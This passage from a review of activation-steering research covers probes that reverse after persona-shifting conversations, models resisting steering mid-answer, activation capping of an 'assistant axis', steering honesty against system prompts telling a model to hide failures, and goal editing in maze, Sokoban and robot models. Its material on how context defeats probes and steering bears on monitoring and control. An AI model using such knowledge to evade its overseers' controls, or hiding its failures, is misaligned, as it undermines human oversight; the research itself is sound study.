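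For each question, the margin is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the incorrect one. If the scores are 3 and −2, the margin is 5. If a conversation changes them to −1 and 2, the margin becomes −3, and the probe now classifies the incorrect answer as the factual one.

In one conversation, a model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both to it as though it had. The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin on questions about each conversation's subject became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

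| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

At the same point in the same conversation, the direction kept its meaning for questions about sound in a vacuum but reversed it for questions about chakras, so it had not simply degraded for all questions. An experimenter who checked the probe only on generic questions would have missed the reversal.

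The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. It moved much less after stories that were plainly science fiction. The change was partly reversed when a final exchange had the model criticise its earlier claims about chakras, though the margin did not rise above zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts to a role rather than changing its beliefs. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed.

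The probe reads the activations after the model already has its answer, so these results don't yet involve steering. To test steering, the researchers found a different direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction made the model say "yes" more often with no conversation in the prompt and after the consciousness conversation, but less often after the chakra conversation.

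The effect reversed in one of the two conversations, which shows that reversal can happen but is little evidence of how common it is. The steering test also used a "yes" direction rather than the factuality direction whose margins reversed, so neither result explains the other.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also return to its task while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

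In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards a feature for body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100, and the second scored 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers, and the restart improved the answer in 3.8 per cent. Each of the four smaller models restarted successfully in less than 1 per cent of answers. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. They counted only explicit restarts, so these figures leave out any answer in which a model gradually returned to the question without saying so.

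To look for a cause inside the model, they compared answers paired with the right question to the same answers paired with wrong questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate by about a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Zeroing random features of similar activity left successful restarts at 4.2 per cent. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most restarts still happen without them. Only about half of them are more active on off-topic text, so it is hard to call them off-topic detectors.

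The model may not need to detect the steering itself to restart an answer. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of these runs, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of the matched steered runs. About 95 per cent of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. So reading the off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, and the steering vector mainly makes the second attempt less likely to succeed.

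After the model returns to the subject, it stays there better than its recent text alone seems to explain. On a separate relevance score, steered answers got 8.7 with no help and 30.4 when they continued from an on-topic passage of matched length. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Part of this gap may come from selection, because an answer counts as a recovery only if its second attempt improved, while the comparison passages were not filtered this way.

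In these restarts, the context outweighs the vector, since the user's question stays in the prompt throughout. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic raised successful restarts from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent, though most steered answers still did not recover. For the trip assistant, the written request could protect the booking from an irrelevant vector in the same way, but it could equally counteract a vector that the developer wanted.

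### Effects that outlast the steering

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that a steering vector often keeps influencing the answer after it is switched off, which suggests that it does not have to counteract the context at every token. They steered for one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, and then let the model continue without steering. On four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, this brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less loss of accuracy on general tests. The targets were refusal of harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer.

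For example, once a vector has made the model write "Sorry", the most natural continuation is a refusal, so the text already written can sustain the refusal without the vector. The decay in the ten-turn test is compatible with this explanation, because earlier text has much less influence on the reply to a new, unrelated request.

Zhu and Zhu also show how strength can replace duration, at least within one attention layer. If steering with strength λ covers several tokens, they propose steering one of them with strength

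β = λ × (total attention on the steered tokens) / (attention on that one token)

When five tokens receive equal attention, steering each at a strength of 0.1 is equivalent to steering one at 0.5, and the match in attention output is exact if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. When steering one token was compared with steering 128 in OLMo 3 7B, the strength calculated this way gave the closest match in attention output of those tested. The calculation does not identify the best strength for behaviour, which was chosen by experiment.

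The format tests are harder to explain by an opening word, because the model had to reason at length about a mathematics problem before giving its answer in a box or in plain text. The edited state at the end of the prompt might have stayed in the cache and influenced later tokens, or the steering might have changed the early reasoning in ways that led to the right format. Zhu and Zhu leave this open. Giving the generated reasoning to an unsteered model and checking which format it used would help distinguish these explanations.

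Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, made a similar comparison for repeated steering. Vitenko tried to stop a reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, from writing paragraphs that second-guess its work and begin with words such as "Wait". To build the vector, Vitenko used a pair of trained models that convert an activation into a written description and back. At 35 points where the model was about to express doubt, the description included a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with an ordinary next step and averaged the resulting changes in activation into one direction.

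Adding this direction at every paragraph break removed 99 to 100 per cent of detected doubt from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. Vitenko then reprocessed the text of 789 steered answers with and without the steering. The probabilities of 99.1 per cent of later tokens changed by less than 20 per cent, so the edits in the cache had little influence apart from their effect on the text.

This does not necessarily contradict the collapse in the 20-turn test, where steering acted on every generated token. If steering acts on only one token in fifty, the toy layer above adds at most 0.01 to the push. However, the reported reduction in doubt may be too high, because Vitenko's count includes only English expressions, and at full steering strength the model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its answers to competition problems.

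The persistence also reduced accuracy, especially on harder problems. With steering switched on after the first 256 tokens, the vector shortened answers to GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by only 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points from 50 per cent. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems at five levels, the loss grew from nothing at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. Answers to hard problems probably need more of their checks, and a direction that suppresses doubt equally at every break also suppresses the check that would catch a mistake. The trip assistant would have the same problem if it were still being steered towards briskness when it should stop and ask before paying.

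### A limit instead of a push

Steering with a fixed vector adds the same amount however far the model has drifted. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared this with two rules that act only when needed. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to hide its failures or to be dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion. Both rules measure how far the current state lies along the steering direction and leave it unchanged if it is past a threshold. Otherwise, one rule moves the state to a set value, and the other reflects it across the threshold.

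The honesty test used 20 five-turn scenarios, and in each turn a simulated user asked about a different hidden part of a failure. The compassion test used 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. The fixed vector and both selective rules maintained the trait to the end, despite the hostile system prompt. But the fixed vector caused the most repetition in both tests. In the compassion test, coherence declined over the ten turns with the fixed vector but held steady with the selective rules.

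A badly placed threshold can still cause harm. On Llama, ordinary text often fell below the honesty threshold, so the rule that moves states to a set value also acted on that text and lowered scores on general tests.

Activation capping applies a similar rule to a model's whole persona. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues compared a model's activations when it answered as its usual helpful assistant and when it played other characters. They call the direction of the main difference the assistant axis. In conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature, the activations tended to move away from the assistant end, and the model became more likely to behave strangely or harmfully.

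Capping sets a limit on this movement. Let a be the axis as a vector of length one, let p = h·a be the position of the state h along it, and let τ be the limit. Then

- if p is below τ, h becomes h + (τ − p)a;
- otherwise, h stays the same.

Suppose capping sets a minimum of 3. A state at 5 stays at 5, and a state at 1 moves up to 3. A fixed push of 2 would also move the state at 1 to 3, but it would move the state at 5 to 7. If a long conversation lowered the state to −4, the fixed push would raise it only to −2, while capping would return it to 3. Capping therefore adds nothing when earlier tokens have already raised the state enough, and adds more the further the context lowers it. Lu and colleagues found that capping stabilized the model in conversations that had caused drift and against prompts that assigned it a harmful persona.

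Capping offers no protection if the meaning of the axis changes. The chakra conversation, in which the model came to call itself a god, would be a good test because it contains the kind of persona change that capping should prevent and also reversed the meaning of another direction. Even if the axis kept its meaning, capping would keep the trip assistant in its assistant persona but would not supply information about who was travelling or the budget.

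### Lasting styles and lasting goals

The clearest evidence that steering persists is for topics, manners and habits of reasoning. The multi-turn concept tests measure whether a subject keeps coming up, and the refusal and politeness tests measure how the model responds. Steering for honesty is closer to steering toward a goal, because the model has to disclose particular facts over several turns. But the system prompt supplied those facts, and the vector made the model more willing to admit them.

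Herbster and colleagues also tested their honesty vector in *Among Us*, a game in which a few impostors try to deceive the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors raised the crew's share of wins from 49 per cent to 95 or 80 per cent, depending on the selective rule, because it made the impostors bad at deceiving the crew. A lasting disposition can thus determine whether a long task succeeds, without the vector having to contain a plan.

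Of the tasks in these experiments, the final-answer formats come closest to an instruction that the model must carry forward and obey later. They involve only one requirement, with two options that the model already knows, and the end of the solution is an obvious cue. Requirements tied to a place in the text are much harder without such a cue. In a single-answer test in *DIAL*, the adapter steered Gemma 2 9B with no instruction in the prompt. It met 73.1 per cent of requirements that applied to the whole answer, such as length or letter case, and 48.5 per cent of those that concerned particular words or positions. When a particular word had to appear at a particular position, it succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.5 per cent for a written instruction. The adapter had access to the instruction at every token, so it had not lost the content, but while it could maintain a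 style, it mostly failed to act at the right point in the text.

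## Experiments on game-playing networks and robots

In a maze or a box-pushing puzzle, a program can check whether an agent reached its goal and record its route and number of moves. Solving these tasks takes many actions in the right order, which few of the text experiments required. The networks that play these games are much smaller than language models, and researchers can sometimes match parts of a network to places on the board.

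### One number in a maze

Goal steering began with *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), in which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a cheese-seeking network that other researchers had trained by reward on randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step, it receives an image of the whole maze and chooses one of four directions or stays put.

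During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time, and more often when the cheese was near the fork. The network therefore seems to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

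About halfway through the network, the state consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like a map of the maze. By looking at these maps, the researchers found 11 channels in which high values marked the cheese. They checked this by replacing the values in those channels with values from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry mostly the position of the cheese.

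Then they set just one of the 32,768 numbers to +5.5, in one of the 11 channels. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number.

To measure this control, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a target n steps away, they took the probabilities of the n moves along the direct route and computed their geometric mean:

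P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways they had not found. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to target, although the edit still made the agent more likely to head for them.

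These are per-step averages, so they make the control look better than it is. At a steady 0.647 per step, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is about 1 per cent, and at 0.695 it is about 3 per cent. The agent reaches the target more often than that because it can pause or take a wrong turn and still get there.

The edit selects only a target, one of 256 positions on a map that the network already has, and the network's existing route-finder works out the moves. In a maze with different walls, the same edit leads to different moves, because the later layers combine the marked position with the walls around it. This gives more control than an on/off switch. But the map has no place for an ordered goal such as "first the cheese, then the corner", and nothing in the experiment suggests that an edit could add one.

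### Vectors that mark a place

The researchers also made ordinary steering vectors for the maze network. Their cheese vector is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

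These results make sense if the vector marks a place rather than a desire for cheese. They also suggest that the difference-of-means method could miss the location information that a single activation controls. Averaging over many mazes with the cheese in different places would spread the mark across the whole map, so the resulting vector would probably not steer the agent toward any particular place.

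A second vector came from opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. In one example, adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector had both effects at once, and Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two did not interfere. However, these effects are easy to combine, because at a fork between the cheese and the corner, ignoring the cheese and heading for the corner both mean taking the path to the corner.

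### Changing a plan square by square

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban, on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes, had also learned a planning procedure. The network's designers did not build one in. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

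The researchers trained two linear probes. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or that the agent never will. The other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or that it never will. Although they used only the 32 numbers for that square, the probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

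The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving. In some levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but had to wait three steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that moves along the corridor and takes longer when the corridor is longer.

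To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route. They repeated the "never" edits at every step and stopped the directional edit once the agent had made that move. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

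The table shows the percentage of successes in 200 levels of each type. In one type the agent could take two paths, and in the other it could push a box along two routes. The random vectors were similar in length to the probe vectors.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
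| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors did surprisingly well in most of these tests, though their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 points between sets. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. If so, some of the effect comes from where the researchers made the edits rather than from the vectors they used. The probe vectors were still far more successful. In the paper's examples, the arrows also changed to the long route, so the agent seems to have formed a worse plan and carried it out.

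Each of these edits is linear, since it adds a fixed vector to the 32 numbers for one square. But no single direction means "take the long route". Adding the "never" vector at all 64 squares would mark both routes as closed, and adding the "down" vector everywhere would mark every square as one to enter by moving down. The edits could be stacked into one vector of 2,048 numbers covering the whole board, but that vector would be specific to one level, and the researchers could build it only because they already knew where the long route was.

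The local edits can be combined because the network stores them in separate places, so "down" at one square does not merge with "right" at the next. The layout of the board determines the order of the moves. Sokoban therefore has separate places for separate roles, which a language model would also need for a request about Bob and Ann.

The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the agent also had to fill in most of the plan. Marking more squares helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong. Leaving out the "never" edits reduced success, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

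Bush and colleagues also used edits to improve the agent's plan. They made 200 levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. Some edits marked that the agent would step into the corridor, and others that it would push the box out of the way. Both kinds enabled the agent to solve levels it had failed, at least in some layers. In the second layer, the edit for the step was highly successful, while the edit for the box did no better than a random vector. In the third layer, the edit for the box worked much better than the one for the step.

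This edit comes closer to specifying a goal than anything in the maze experiments, because it supplied a conclusion the agent had not yet reached. However, the agent could usually reach that conclusion without the edit if it had time to wait, and the researchers had to write it in the network's internal representation, at the right square and in the right layer.

### Robot speed and height

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Most such models start from a language model that can process images, so researchers can steer them in much the same way as language models.

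In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt to steer such models. They looked for units in the feed-forward layers whose output favours related words, such as "slow" or "up", and held groups of these units at a fixed activation. In simulation, "fast" units produced movements that were on average 28 per cent larger than "slow" units did. On a physical arm, "low" and "slow" worked, but "high" and "fast" gave much the same results as no steering. Steering random units had little effect, and adding the words to the prompt had less effect than steering the chosen units.

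In the physical speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered model's movements, and Häon and colleagues only recorded what the steered model would have done at each point. The test therefore shows that steering changed the proposed movements, but not whether a slowed robot would still finish its task.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much steering harmed task performance and tried to reduce the harm with feedback. Their feedback rule adjusts the steering strength based on the gap between the current height or speed and a target, using the gap's size, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. They also trained a separate controller for each task, rewarding it for both steering and finishing the task.

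The table averages their results for the model OpenVLA over four groups of simulated tasks. The aim was to make the arm move higher or faster.

| Method | Average height (m) | Task success, height steering (%) | Average speed (cm/s) | Task success, speed steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.79 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 71.4 |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 0.76 | 27.4 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| Feedback rule | 0.79 | 71.0 | 14.3 | 72.5 |
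| Trained controller | 0.79 | 73.9 | 14.2 | 76.1 |

Feedback prevented the collapse in task success, but the average height and speed were the same as with no steering. Babu and colleagues point out that these averages include the time the arm spends near the table or standing still. Their alternative measures, which count only height or speed above a threshold, also changed little under feedback, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. In these tasks, the controllers seem to have preserved task success largely by barely changing the arm's movement.

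A separate set of pick-and-place tasks provides better evidence that feedback can ease the trade-off between speed and success. The feedback rule raised the average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and the success rate from 40 to 46 per cent. The trained controller raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 49 per cent. A fixed steering strength raised the speed more, to 25.2 cm/s, but only 15 per cent of attempts succeeded.

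Much of the difficulty is timing. When the task was to put a mug in a microwave, a constant upward push made the arm hit the top of the microwave, whereas the trained controller pushed less while the mug was going in. The model computes each action from the current image alone, so its activations at one moment cannot contain the arm's speed, and the feedback rule has to get the speed from outside the network. Similarly, an experimenter who switches vectors after a booking has to keep track of the plan outside the model.

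### Choosing an object

Choosing between objects is closer to choosing a goal than setting a speed is. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered the robot model π0.5 with a linear probe that predicts a feature of the coming behaviour, such as which object the arm will pick up. Like activation capping, the method intervenes only when the prediction is outside a target range, and it then adds the smallest vector that brings the prediction back inside.

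The table shows how often the arm made the preferred choice. The first test was in simulation, with 100 attempts per method, and the others used a physical arm, with 50 each. The third column of figures gives the results for Häon and colleagues' method.

| Preferred choice | No steering (%) | Prompt (%) | Fixed unit activations (%) | Probe-based steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
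| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

All four are choices between things the arm sometimes did without steering. For the last two, Buurmeijer and colleagues checked only whether the arm handled the chosen object successfully. The results are therefore good evidence that steering can select a target, but they do not show whether the arm finished the task, for example by putting the banana in the blender.

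### Replaying old movements

Activation patching can transfer much more information than a single vector can. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot model's activations at every step of one task, then inserted them step by step while the model had a different scene and instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5, the model's movements matched the recorded task rather than the requested one 99.6 per cent of the time, and the model completed the requested task in only 2.6 per cent of episodes. With random replacements of equal size, the movements matched the recorded task about as often as chance would predict. Patching was much less effective on two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T, with match rates of 52 and 57 per cent.

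They repeated the test on a physical arm that had learned to stack blocks and to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they transplanted activations from the block task, the arm reached for the blocks in all 26 attempts, although the instruction was about the toy. In the other direction, the transplant worked in 18 of 26 attempts.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position and either closed on empty air or picked up another block there. Without the transplant, it went to the object's new position. The transplanted activations replayed movements tied to particular coordinates rather than making the arm pursue the object.

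In π0.5, Grant and colleagues replaced the output of the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements, for every planned action. The camera image could hardly affect what came after that, so the method nearly guarantees a replay. The result does not rule out that the model represents the object as a goal.

Other experiments in the same paper looked for that representation in the part of the model that processes images and language. When several tasks shared one scene, removing the instruction reduced π0.5's success from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent. With no instruction given, editing the activations at the instruction's position restored the choice of goal in four of the five models tested, but random edits and edits for the wrong task did not.

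In the part that generates movements, the researchers found 20 of 1,024 dimensions that were enough to identify the task. Replacing only these dimensions' values with those from another task left the original task intact for three of five task pairs and mostly intact for a fourth. As with the probes on text, activations that were enough to identify a goal did not necessarily control it.

Some of these models also have trouble following structured instructions given in words. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. So if a steering vector failed to convey "do not" to this model, we would learn little about steering.

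### From boards to text

The maze and Sokoban results suggest that if the travel assistant keeps the destination in one place and uses it in every later step, a small edit there could change the search, the booking and the email together. Such a place would be harder to find in a language model than the cheese channels, which looked like maps. Each square on a Sokoban board also has the same position in the network in every level, and the network applies the same weights at every square, so one "down" vector works anywhere on the board. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token, but the third step of a plan has no fixed position in the text, and the model might mention it early, late or not at all.

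The games are also easier because the board shows most of what the agent needs to know. As in the key-and-gate example, a constant edit can produce a changing sequence of moves because the network's input is updated at every step. The travel assistant, by contrast, has to remember that 220 euros are left, because a hotel search page will not show that. Language models that play in text-based grid worlds fall somewhere between these two cases.

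The displaced-object test, however, would transfer directly to language agents. If a vector makes an assistant book a trip to Lisbon, a researcher could change the fares, reorder the search results or make the first hotel unavailable. The vector has selected a goal if the assistant adapts and still arranges a trip to Lisbon, but has only reproduced a sequence of actions if the assistant clicks on the third result because the Lisbon flight used to be there.

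## Experiments on plans inside language models

A language model's text sometimes depends on a word it has not yet written. For example, the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names a profession. If the model represents the later word in advance, editing that representation might change both the word and the text that leads up to it.

### What counts as a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a latent plan as an internal state that causes the model both to write a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to write text that prepares for it (backward planning).

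A probe that predicts a later word establishes neither condition. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no plan. The second condition also excludes some cases where a representation causes a later word. At the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model can write "is" without representing the answer, so it did not choose "is" to prepare for "Austin".

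Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

One experiment looked for a plan using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but compute a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely as the next word, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in examples the models had got wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. Neither edit did much where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default.

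Holding the model's other features fixed made the effect much weaker, so the planned word seems to influence the article mostly through intermediate features. Steering with the planning features often made a model write the planned word but seldom made it write an article. These features apparently affect the choice of article only where the sentence already calls for one, much as the vector in the key-and-gate example worked only together with the key.

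### Changing the rhyme of a couplet

Rhyme tests planning over a longer distance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit also removed the simile, so it changed the wording leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

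*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a test that needs only a difference of means, and ran it on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers made each vector from 85 lines with the target rhyme and 85 with the original rhyme. They added it with a strength of 1.5 at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

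In one example, the first line ended with "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A model could also swap the last word without preparing for it by choosing earlier words that lead to it. To measure preparation, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text has no rhyme cue, but "bathed in a golden" still makes "light" a likely completion, while "where true joy will" does not.

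In nearly all the models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were weak at rhyming. With steering, the words that filled the gaps had the target rhyme about as often as they had the original rhyme without it. The vector therefore also changed the preparation for the rhyme, to the extent that a model prepared for it.

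Steering a model to one exact word was harder. Maar and colleagues tried, on a single test line, to make the couplet end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

Steering is applied at one token, but its main effect comes several words later. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads transmit much of this effect. They attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they change the prediction substantially only at some points, usually near the end of the line. Copying just these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect at the points examined in four couplets. The experimenter therefore does not have to choose when the steering takes effect, because the network already determines that.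 Similarly, in the Sokoban planner, marking the first square of a route was enough for the agent to fill in most of the rest.

Other researchers found less planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation because features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identify a rhyme early but seldom prepare for it far ahead. Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as part of a plan only if suppressing it changes the next word, the target and some of the words between them. Maar and colleagues look for any preparation above chance, averaged over many couplets.

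### Answer nouns and their articles

Maar and colleagues used the same method on questions, with pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They steered at or near the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Some test questions pointed strongly to one noun, while others, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale", allowed either.

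Steering made the target noun more frequent on both kinds of question, and it worked quite well on the open ones. On questions that pointed to the other noun, the target still appeared much less often than when a question asked for it. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" to one that takes "a" also made "an" rarer and "a" more common.

This result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. Questions about an eye need "an" and questions about a heart need "a", so the difference-of-means vector can promote the article directly as well as the noun. It could then change both without the noun influencing the article.

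A smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B suggests that this sometimes happens. The model answered questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Each answer started with "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before it wrote the number. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8 per cent of answers but never changed the number. When the correct answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb in 9.4 per cent and the number in 9.0 per cent. The same steering had a much larger effect on the question about keys, producing "is" in 93 per cent of answers and "1" in 58 per cent. Simply putting "is" into the prompt never produced "1", so the vector must have changed the number in that case by some means other than changing the verb.

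Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan for an answer is spread over several positions and layers, which would explain why editing one position in one layer only partly replaces the noun. They think the plan is more spread out when the question gives more information. If a question mentions tusks, a trunk and large ears, later tokens can attend to each of those words directly and bypass the edit. A simpler possibility is that the vector was too weak to override the question. They used a strength of 1.5 throughout, and a higher strength might have replaced the noun more often.

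### From the last word to the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where 14 models from three families store the rhyme. Linear probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word, and in the largest model of each family they predicted it clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line.

Ma and Rui tested whether the models use this information by copying activations at one token between prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the word in the prompt the activations came from. The table shows the percentages when they patched every layer at that token.

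| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the copy at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the influence of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, and that of the line break rose to a peak of 63 per cent at layer 33. Five attention heads seem to carry the information from the last word to the line break. Copying only what these heads carried changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of lines. These figures come from just five pairs of prompts, but steering vectors tested on many more gave consistent results. The vectors produced the target rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of lines when added at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

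Steering at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan than steering at the first line's last word, because the line break has no sound of its own to rhyme with. Patching the last word in an early layer is close to changing the word in the prompt. If the network processes "fright" as "fear", the second line will rhyme with "fear" whether the model plans the rhyme or looks back for it only when it reaches the end of the line. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Most of the models can be steered only at the last word, so the case that they plan rests on the gap-filling test.

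### How long to reason

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the length of this reasoning is already determined when it begins. Linear probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation above 0.8 in several models.

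The researchers then computed a difference-of-means vector between each of four harder levels of mathematics problems and the easiest level. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosines of about 0.99) and were longer for harder problems. Adding their average made the models reason for longer and subtracting it made them reason more briefly, while the length of the final answer stayed the same.

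More reasoning improved accuracy slightly, with average gains on three sets of problems of 0.46 to 2.35 percentage points across five models at favourable steering strengths. The largest single gain was 5.83 points on the AIME 2024 competition, equivalent to fewer than two of its 30 problems. All five models were from the Qwen family or built on it.

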